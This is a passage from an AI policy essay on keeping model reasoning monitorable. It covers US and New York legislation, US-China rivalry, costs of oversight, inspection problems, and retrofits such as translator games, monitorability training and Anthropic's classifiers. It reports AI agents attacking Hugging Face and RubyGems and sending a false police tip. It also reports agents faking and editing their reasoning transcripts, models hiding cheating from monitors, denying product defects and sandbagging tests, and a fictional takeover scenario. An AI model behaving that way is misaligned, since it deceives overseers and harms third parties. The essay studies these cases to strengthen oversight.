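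The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might, for example, require every developer to publish the results of the same monitorability test. Forbidding a design would probably be harder, since the act relies on disclosure and on frameworks that the companies write.

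### Three bills in Congress

Many campaigners want the government to write the rules instead. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed a letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They argue that transparency will "continue to fall short" without such standards.

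By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much they would require of a developer before the government blocks a model.

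| Bill | Who tests the models | What the developer has to meet | How it might reach a design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | The government blocks a model it considers dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Government approval before release | The regulator withholds approval |
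| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | The standards cover monitorability, or the regulator requires more human oversight |

The FRONTIER Act is the least likely to affect a choice like recurrent depth, because the regulator would have to conclude that the finished model was dangerous before acting, and a model can be hard to monitor without having caused harm. An earlier version, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan's support, relied on audits, incident reports and risk assessments. It was also meant to spare companies from differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

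Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval from a model whose reasoning nobody could follow. Whether it would do so depends on the approval criteria. The regulator might also hesitate to reject a model over a drop in a test score when the developer had already spent heavily on training it. A developer that knew the criteria in advance would have a reason to choose a more readable design before training.

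The SAFE AI Act draft could apply most directly to recurrent depth. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues see this mainly as a way to stop AI from doing AI research entirely by itself. But a regulator could reasonably argue that oversight isn't meaningful if people can't follow a system's reasoning. A developer could answer that people can oversee it by watching its actions, and a court might have to decide.

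The draft also covers models a company uses only internally, which would close the gap that may exist in Europe. Its embedded evaluators resemble those in Amodei's plan and would notice a design change long before a leak to the press revealed it. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a developer could release nine generations before the standards applied.

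### The argument from accountability

*Suspicious Minds*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (Lawfare, November 2026), defends readable reasoning as a condition of accountability, whereas safety researchers usually defend it as a way to prevent harm. Its conclusion, that developers can't sacrifice scrutiny for greater capability, depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

The incidents of 2026 make it hard to deny that AI agents now do things for which somebody should be held responsible. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service for distributing software, in May, and independent researchers discovered this only later. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. These agents affected organizations that had not agreed to take part in a test. A developer might object that the agents were not ordinary products and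 that some were working without their usual safeguards, which may reduce the blame.

The argument also works only if accountability requires knowing how the harm came about. This seems right for punishment, because a company that ignored warnings deserves a heavier penalty than one that took every reasonable precaution. It is less clearly right for compensation, because the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A victim could then focus on showing whose model did the damage, without having to explain why, though nobody would learn from the compensation how to prevent another attack.

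The argument also assumes that written reasoning can supply this knowledge, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack mostly supports that assumption. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

The same investigation shows why such evidence is imperfect. The agents had extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been successfully altered in places. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. Courts check unreliable testimony against other evidence, and investigators of AI agents can likewise compare the agents' reasoning with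 a log of their actions, provided the agents can't edit the log.

Henry would rather have investigators examine what a model computes than what it writes. Nobody is known to have done this for the main model in the attack, and METR couldn't even question it afterwards because OpenAI said it was no longer available. This suggests a law that would be much less burdensome than requiring every model to be readable: developers could be required to preserve the model and tamper-proof records after a serious incident. That would take some storage and engineering time but would not make the product worse.

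The last premise, that accountability should take priority over capability, is hard to accept without exceptions. If engineers can verify a model's bridge design, the public loses little when the model's reasoning is obscure. Pachocki's point about defending against other dangerous AI also implies that refusing a more capable model can harm people. The premise is more convincing for agents that can act quickly, in secret and against people who never agreed to the risk. O'Keefe and Winter therefore seem to make a stronger case for restricting where companies may use unreadable models than for banning companies from building them.

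### Choosing a standard

A rule of either sort would need a test that companies can't easily pass without doing what the rule intends, so the details of scoring matter. On OpenAI's monitorability score, a monitor that catches 90% of misbehavior and clears 80% of honest work rates the same as one that catches 80% and clears 90%, although the second misses twice as much misbehavior. A company could switch from the first to the second to reduce false alarms without changing its score.

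A developer could also test its model at high reasoning effort, where it writes more and is easier to monitor, but sell it mostly at a lower setting. Worse, it could train the model to score well on the test, so a legal threshold might encourage the same training that taught Baker and colleagues' model to hide its cheating. The model itself may also game the test, since recent models often recognize when they are being tested.

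Car regulators had this problem with a much simpler machine. Volkswagen installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars had the software by the time American regulators exposed the practice in 2015. Researchers first noticed something wrong when they measured exhaust on the road. AI inspectors could do the equivalent by sampling a model's reasoning from ordinary use, but this would raise questions about customers' privacy.

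A rule could also keep a technique in use after a better one is found. If the law requires a readable chain of thought, a developer that finds a more reliable way to read a network's internal activity will still have to maintain the old method. Samwald and colleagues avoid this in the European code by recognizing other methods that achieve equal or better safety. But this lets a company drop readable reasoning for a replacement that may not work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", as Henry notes. A regulator could require developers to keep reasoning readable until they show that the replacement catches at least as much on the same cases.

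The British government has so far chosen not to impose rules like these. In October 2026, AISI announced a plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* to work out good practice with developers and other governments. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", although the results could later inform formal technical standards. It thought AI's progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee it, and risks were now appearing earlier, during model development.

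This caution has a good technical basis. In December, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, so a government that fixed a threshold now might pick the wrong one. Developers also let the institute test unreleased models, which puts it in a good position to learn from them, but they might be less open with a body that could punish them.

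But best practice doesn't change what a company gains by ignoring it. Waiting is also risky, because the decline in monitorability that Taylor and colleagues measured may continue. The models of 2028 might be unable to meet a standard based on those of 2026, and by then companies and their customers would depend on the less readable designs.

### What American railroads had to pay

American railroads show what can happen when a government imposes an expensive safety measure on a whole industry. In September 2008, a commuter train near Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress required railroads to install *positive train control*, a system that automatically stops a train before certain kinds of accident. They had until the end of 2015 to install it on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

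The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, estimated in 2010 that the system would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on how it discounted future spending. It put the safety benefits at $440 million to $674 million, so the estimated cost was about 20 times the estimated safety benefit. The railroads still had to pay most of the cost, which few would have done voluntarily, even without competition.

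They were also late. In 2015, with the work far from finished and railroads threatening to halt some traffic, Congress extended the deadline to 2018 and allowed further extensions to 2020. At the end of 2020, 12 years after the law passed, the system was running on all 57,536 miles of route where it was required.

It worked partly because Congress specified what the system had to prevent, such as collisions between trains and derailments from excessive speed, and largely left the technology to the railroads. Inspectors could also count the miles of equipped track and check that a train stopped when it should. Monitorability is harder to measure. A regulator could more easily check simple duties, such as whether a company monitors all its agents and how fast staff respond to alerts, but a developer could meet those duties and still choose a less readable design.

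Such a delay would also be much more damaging in AI. A railroad that finishes five years late still ends up with safer trains on the same track, but an AI developer given five more years would have replaced its models many times, and each new design might make the required monitoring harder.

Finally, a railroad can't move its track to another country. The rule put railroads at some disadvantage to trucking companies, which didn't have to pay for it, but no foreign railroad could take over the route from Los Angeles to Chicago. AI developers can withhold a model from Europe or any other market whose rules they dislike, or do more of their work where the rules are looser. A law that binds every developer in one country also doesn't slow developers in another, and customers can reach most models over the internet.

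## Rivalry between the United States and China

A law that binds every American developer does not slow Chinese ones, so some people argue that a country that accepts slower or weaker systems for the sake of oversight gives its rival the lead. In September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks.

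*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, dramatizes this choice. An American company finds signs that its best AI system, which reasons in a form people can't read, is working against it. A Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending, the company keeps using the system for fear of losing the race, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company returns to weaker models that reason in English and takes over computing power from its American competitors to make up for lost time, and a small group of people stays in control. The story illustrates why the size of the lead matters, since two months leaves little room for caution. Both endings are invented, so they aren't evidence about what would happen.

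The argument against oversight holds only if the actual US lead is small enough for oversight to erase, and if China would refuse to accept similar losses in performance.

### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead run from almost nothing to most of a year. On the research group Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that AISI found a gap of four to seven months between two recent open models, both Chinese, and the closed models they matched on hacking tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

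Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared to close much of the gap in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models while costing 40% less. But a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

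Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at around 3% in October. These figures don't contradict Epoch AI's, because a small difference in score can still take months to make up. By late November, the worry in China was about falling further behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a gap of up to nine months and lists American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

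Part of the disagreement comes from how people calculate the gap. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model seldom has the same score as an American one. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 158 in July, and a Chinese model scores 154 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if one counts from the weaker American model and three months behind if one counts from the stronger. scaling01 prefers to draw a straight line between the two American models, which reaches 154 in April and makes the gap six months.

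### Turning a cost into months

To find out how much of a seven-month lead oversight would use up, one has to convert its cost into time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold each year as algorithms improve. A developer that needs more computing power because of oversight can therefore reach the same level on its old budget by waiting. If oversight multiplies the training computation by x, the wait is

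delay in years = ln x ÷ ln 6

If oversight increases the computation needed by 20% (x = 1.2), the delay is about 1.2 months. If it doubles the computation, the delay is about 4.6 months. An American lead of seven months would shrink to 5.8 months in the first case and 2.4 in the second. With a lead of only four months, doubling the computation would put the United States slightly behind.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year, and *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a figure of threefold. The delay in months changes accordingly:

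| Extra training computation | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

If algorithms didn't improve at all, waiting would never make up the difference, and the developer would have to buy more chips.

There is also reason to think the formula overstates the delay. It counts only better algorithms, but leading models also improve because developers use more computing power every year. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain about 0.55 points a year, of which algorithms account for roughly 0.3. A developer that needs 20% more computing power for the same performance loses a sixth of its effective computing power and drops about 0.03 points (0.168 × ln 1.2). At the overall rate of progress, it makes that up in about three weeks. If it needs twice the computing power, it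 catches up in about two and a half months. Using the overall rate seems fairer, because estimates of the gap between the countries also count progress from all sources. The calculation assumes that the developer's computing power keeps growing as fast as before.

A developer that spends 20% more on every model stays 1.2 months behind where it would have been. This delay doesn't grow with each model unless the models help build their successors, in which case a weaker model slows work on the next one. Deliberate waits also accumulate. If Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days were added to each generation, three generations would take six to nine months longer, about the whole American lead. Chinese progress might also slow if Chinese developers learn as much from American models as the crackdown on distillation suggests.

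A loss in capability can also be expressed as a delay. The best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since reasoning models appeared, so a model that scores two points lower is about 1.7 months behind. This conversion is rough too. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by eight points, or four months, since January 2026, but at 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months.

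Nobody has published how many points GPT-6 Astra would have lost with a more readable design, or how much extra training computation it would have needed. The 20% is only an example. If the true figure is close to it, the United States could accept that disadvantage and stay ahead, by most estimates of its lead over China. If readable reasoning means giving up improvements in pre-training, the disadvantage could be far larger and would grow each year.

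### Costs that don't convert

These calculations apply to training, which a developer does once per model. Monitors and longer chains of thought use computing power every time the model runs, and the sixfold rate doesn't measure that use. The extra computing doesn't directly delay the developer, which has its best model on the same day either way, but it limits how much the developer can use the model.

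In the earlier invented example, the more readable model needed 60% more computing power per answer. A country with a fixed number of chips could then get only 62.5% as many answers (1 ÷ 1.6). It would need 60% more chips to make up the difference, so the country with more chips can more easily accept this kind of oversight. The American government is trying to make sure the United States has more chips. It tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The restrictions may also give Chinese developers, with fewer chips to spare, more reason to skip the monitoring.

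Oversight that uses extra compute at inference slows a country in the race when AI agents carry out its AI research, because it can run fewer agents and therefore fewer experiments. In some military and security work, a check that takes a minute may come too late, however far ahead the country is. But a government could require close monitoring of agents that can change critical systems without requiring it for chat assistants.

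### What Chinese developers do

Outsiders can read more of the reasoning of leading Chinese models than of American ones, which fits poorly with the claim that China would refuse to accept worse performance to keep its systems open to oversight. DeepSeek trained R1 to keep its reasoning readable, and Roytburg and colleagues found Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning the most helpful of any they tested. The leading American companies show only summaries. Many of the best Chinese models also have open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and see everything they write. The Straits Times noted in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that developers have promoted open weights partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and modify the models.

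Commercial strategy probably explains much of this. A company trying to win users from better-known rivals gains by giving its model away, and it can't hide the reasoning of a model that anyone can run. A Chinese company that took the lead might start hiding its models' reasoning from imitators, as OpenAI did. Releasing a model openly also doesn't show that a company is cautious, since users can remove the safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't even stop it from attempting attacks when UK AISI / CAISI tested it.

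Chinese researchers are working on unwritten reasoning too. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), a team from ByteDance (TikTok's parent company) and several universities described looped models with up to 2.6 billion parameters that matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. These were small research models, but getting more out of a small model would obviously appeal to a company short of hardware.

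The Chinese company Zhipu was among the 16 that made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Neither set requires a developer to keep a model's reasoning readable. Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post's author has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. If so, they may see little value in giving up performance for checks on systems that could outwit people.

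Rival companies in China would also find it harder to agree on restraint than those in the United States. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading developers in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. Only the Chinese government could realistically impose restraint on all the Chinese developers.

### What the two governments have signaled

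Beijing has taken some steps in that direction. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Standards that reach back to design and training could cover readable reasoning, which a rule about finished products might miss. A government safety framework had already warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

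Later in November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI pursuing aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk. But jacquesthibs points out that the essay doesn't call for slowing down and that some may read it as the journal's own view. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion is easy to understand, since the United States has been tightening its chip controls at the same time.

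Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI twice that autumn. Their Washington summit on September 25 produced no binding agreement, only a continued dialogue and a plan to discuss how the countries could notify each other of AI incidents (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He didn't say what those were, and China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

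The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, as described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This falls well short of requiring AI systems to have readable reasoning. An officer who approves a target recommended by an AI system is involved in the decision, but has little basis for rejecting it if the system's reasoning is unreadable.

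Neither government has offered to accept worse performance for the sake of oversight. But the Chinese statements don't support the claim that China would certainly refuse, and nobody has tested that claim by proposing specific terms.

### What inspectors would have to check

The two countries would need a way to verify specific terms. For an agreement on readable reasoning, inspectors would first need to know that each country had declared all its powerful models, including those it never sells. They would then need to establish that the models don't do too much of their reasoning without writing it down, and that nobody had trained them to make the written part look harmless. The training would be hard to check even with full cooperation. Anthropic repeatedly failed to notice that its own graders could read the chain of thought, even though it had complete access to its code and good reason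 to look.

Open weights give the United States an advantage here, because American researchers can already run monitorability tests on China's open models without permission, while Chinese researchers can't do the same with Astra or Claude. China would therefore have to take more on trust, unless both countries let a third party test their unreleased models, as AISI does for some American companies. Beijing might not accept AISI in that role, because it is an agency of an American ally.

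A limit on computing power is easier to inspect because large training runs need things that inspectors can count, such as chips, buildings and electricity. A model's architecture is software, so a developer can add a loop with a few lines of code and train the model on the same chips in the same building. The stored parameters might not reveal the loop either, since it is in the program that runs them. Inspectors would have to read that program, which is one of a company's most valuable secrets, and its rivals would worry about what else the inspectors learned.

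They might instead measure how much computation a model does for each token. The hypothetical looped model from earlier has 40 layers but sends each token through 80 layer passes, so it would do about twice as much computation as its size suggests. But a developer could get the same depth without a loop by building 80 separate layers. An agreement would therefore have to limit depth, and even then better pre-training would let models do more within the limit.

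Limits on computing power also weaken with time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation. At those rates, the hardware cost of reaching a given capability would fall to about a fifteenth in two years. Inspectors would have to watch more and more small data centers, though they would at least know what to count.

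Another option is to limit what a model can do without writing anything down, as measured by mathematics tests like the one AISI gave Astra. Inspectors would need supervised access to the running model but not to its code, and the limit would apply whether the ability came from loops, extra layers or better pre-training. But a developer could train its model to fail the tests on purpose, and OpenAI's own tests of Astra suggest that a monitor reading only the reasoning would miss most such failures.

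## Making oversight nearly free

An agreement on readable reasoning would need inspections that developers might evade, and a law works only where a government can enforce it. Another strategy is to develop oversight that requires so little sacrifice that developers adopt it without an agreement or a law. If even a reluctant developer will accept a *retrofit*, an oversight feature added to a system designed without it, then a developer's conscientiousness and country matter much less. Chinese companies could copy a published technique as easily as American ones.

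In the invented game between two firms, a firm keeps oversight when the cost of oversight plus the sales lost because of it (k + m) is less than the loss the firm expects from incidents without oversight (d). A skeptical firm that earns 50 and expects to lose 1 through incidents will drop any check that costs more than 2% of its earnings. A firm that expects to lose nothing will keep a check only if the check improves its product. Researchers therefore have to satisfy the most skeptical developer rather than the average one.

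### Translating answers into a form people can check

The legibility tax first appeared when OpenAI trained one model both to find right answers and to write them so that a weaker model could check them. Kim and Lee separate these jobs in a *decoupled prover-verifier game*. A *solver* learns only to get answers right and then stays fixed. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution, and a smaller *verifier* estimates whether the rewritten solution is correct.

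Like the prover in OpenAI's game, the translator has two roles. The "faithful" one has to keep the solver's final answer, and the "sneaky" one has to argue for a wrong answer. (The researchers give it the right answer so that it knows what to avoid.) The translator writes four versions each time, and its reward depends on how they compare:

v = verifier's score for this version, rescaled so that the four versions average zero

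reward = −2 if the version breaks the rule for its role, or if v is zero or below

reward = v if v is above zero and the version is sneaky, or is faithful to a right answer

reward = −v if v is above zero and the version is faithful to a wrong answer

A faithful version with a v of 1.2 therefore earns 1.2 when the solver was right and −1.2 when it was wrong. The translator can't correct the solver's mistakes, but it has less incentive to make them persuasive.

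Kim and Lee prove a theorem about an idealized game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the translator responds as well as it can. At equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all the translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that anyone could write. If some wrong solution could fool the verifier, the sneaky translator would write it, and the verifier could do better by learning to reject it. Real training may never reach this equilibrium. Unlike the reward in the experiment, the reward in the proof favors convincing translations even when the solver was wrong.

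The experiment used Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, as both solver and translator, and a verifier about a fifth that size. On 1,024 grade-school word problems, 57.0% of the solver's solutions and 56.9% of the translations were correct. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. The translations also became shorter and better organized, but nobody tested whether people could check them more easily, and an even smaller verifier brought little visible improvement.

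The remaining overhead is the translation itself. A translation as long as the solution roughly doubles the computing power needed for that answer. A company that translates only the 5% of answers it wants to inspect would use about 5% more computing power overall, and customers wouldn't have to wait. But if an agent needs approval before each action, every action has to wait for its translation.

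### Training the reasoning to be informative

A translator leaves the model's own chain of thought as it was. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to improve the chain itself with an extra stage of training. A chain of thought that could lead equally well to any output is useless to a monitor, so they reward chains that make the model's actual output more predictable. The model writes several chains and outputs for each prompt, and each chain earns

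reward = log(probability of the output after its own chain ÷ average probability of that output after all the chains)

The researchers also divide the reward by the length of the output. Suppose a model writes four chains, and one of the outputs has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before that division is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, its own chain would have made no difference and the reward would be zero.

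A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase stands for a particular action. To prevent this, the researchers limit how far the model's outputs after a given chain can drift from what the original model would have written after the same chain. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of chains, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. No monitor takes part in training, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for, unlike the model in OpenAI's experiment with penalizing bad thoughts.

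They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors:

| Model and earlier training | Before the retrofit | After the retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained to reason more briefly | Lower ratings for readable and complete reasoning | Regained 56% of the lost rating on science questions and kept 80% of the saving in length |
| A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to pass visible programming tests and evade a monitor | Cheated 86.3% of the time; the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating | Cheated 26.6% of the time; the monitor caught 37.4% |
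| GPT-OSS-120B as a customer-service agent, trained on documents about hiding product defects and about a monitor | Denied a known defect 55.6% of the time; the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials | Denied it 24.5% of the time; the monitor caught 93.1% |

In the programming test, the share of attempts in which the model cheated undetected fell from about 85% to 17%. Most of the remaining cheating still got past the monitor. Simply rewarding longer reasoning achieved much less, with the monitor catching only 3.9% of the cheating.

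The training barely changed the accuracy of an undamaged GPT-OSS-120B. At the stronger of two settings, its score went from 50.4% to 49.6% on graduate-level science questions and from 78.6% to 79.0% on a broad test of knowledge. But its reasoning on the science questions grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115 (81 at the milder setting), which would require more computing power and make answers slower. On tests with harmful requests, however, a smaller model's reasoning became slightly shorter, while monitors got better at predicting whether it would comply.

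A careless version of the retrofit could make a model perform much worse. When Anwar and colleagues removed the limit on drift for the model trained to be brief, its accuracy on science questions was 27.4%, rather than 46.6% with the limit, and its reasoning was nearly four times as long.

Other kinds of training can help too. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on three small models, using prompts that contained a hint, new evidence or pressure to deceive. Averaged over 12 tasks, the standard score rose for every combination of method, model and monitor, but the gains ranged from 0.01 to 30.5 points out of 100, and scores on some individual tasks fell considerably. One method rewards the model when a monitor finds that its reasoning openly admits the influence of the prompt. This puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI and Anthropic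 have been trying to avoid. The study did not test whether the trained models could still hide things when told to.

They also show why a developer should be careful about the scores. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 40% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with it, and a monitor attributes 60% of the answers given with the hint to the hint. The model would have given some of those answers anyway, and nobody can tell which. The monitor's success rate on answers that the hint really caused could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The standard score is based on the best case, so it can make a retrofit look better than it is.

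### When ordinary training helps by itself

Developers might get some monitorability without having to add it later. OpenAI points out that reinforcement learning in effect searches for reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so useful thoughts should tend to stay in the text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports how far this held for two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, programming, science and instruction following.

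Models became easier to monitor mostly in the first 300 of 800 training steps, and the size of the gain depended on the training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ranged from 0.06 for science to 0.17 for following instructions. After step 300, models trained on mathematics lost 0.04 from their peak, while those trained on all the types of data gained another 0.09. Science training made the 4-billion-parameter model harder to monitor on programming questions and even slightly harder on science. Getting better at a task did not reliably make a model easier to monitor.

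A developer could use this by training on instructions last. After 600 steps on the other subjects, another 600 steps on instructions raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller one's from 0.42 to 0.57. Companies already do this sort of training, so changing the order might add little expense.

But the higher scores were associated with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not with answers that depended more on the reasoning. A monitor might see the model mention a hint more often without learning much about how the model reached its answer. Training with longer responses could also reduce the improvement, and training on very hard problems produced almost none. Leading developers rely on both, so they shouldn't count on getting this improvement.

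### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheap

The best evidence that a safeguard can become nearly free comes from a different kind of oversight. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that read users' requests and Claude's replies and block dangerous ones, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. A prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. An updated version reduced the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test, and added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model.

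Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing power for the successor at roughly 1%. Most of the saving comes from a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside Claude's network as it writes. Claude has to compute those numbers anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on one of Google's open models would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier:

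extra computing power = cost of the probe + share passed on × cost of the full check

In the company's test, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for a full check. If a full check takes 25% as much compute as the answer, and the probe takes almost none, oversight adds about 1.4% to the compute used for answers. If the probe flagged half the traffic as suspicious, it would add 12.5%.

The intermediate versions show that the path was not smooth. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

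| Design | Computing power, relative to the old design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attacks | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

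Anthropic first made the system safer in a way that required more computation, then reduced the computation. Some of the reduction came from ordinary engineering, as a newer model and more efficient software cut the larger classifier's computation to about a third. The last design's safety figure is based on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also advertises a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table shows a much smaller fall, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

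The month of testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 was a "shadow deployment", in which a system runs on real traffic without affecting what users see. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, now lists the probe and classifier among the ways leading companies screen their traffic. Competing developers use similar designs, though no law required them to. Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to catch users who want help with hacking, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same idea of screening with little compute before checking thoroughly. OpenAI has a fast filter that looks for biology questions and sends them to a second filter that uses more compute.

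This only partly supports the strategy. The companies all had a strong interest in stopping customers from making weapons with their products, and Anthropic had begun using blocking classifiers in May 2025, before it published the more efficient version. The classifiers also detect dangerous subjects, for which engineers can produce plenty of examples. A model that deceives its developer may not resemble any example they have. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's actions, which has to detect many kinds of misbehavior, still uses a lot of computing power.

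### When the safer method is also the better one

Some safety measures make a company better off, usually within a few months or a year, even if they never prevent an incident. People call these *alignment windfalls*. In the invented game, k + m is negative for such a measure, so even a firm that doesn't care about safety will adopt it. InstructGPT was arguably a windfall, because customers preferred it.

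Anwar and colleagues' retrofit seems to be a small burden rather than a benefit for an undamaged model. Their undamaged GPT-OSS-120B improved from 77.9% to 80.8% on competition mathematics, but that is only about seven more right answers in every 240, on a test with 60 different problems. Its score on science questions fell slightly, and its longer reasoning took computing power that a company could have used for something else.

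The damaged programming model gained far more, with its share of honest solutions rising from 11.2% to 48.6%. But the researchers had picked that model because it cheated so often, and a developer would compare the result with a model that had never learned to cheat. Still, models cheat on programming tasks often enough in real training that some developers might gain from the retrofit.

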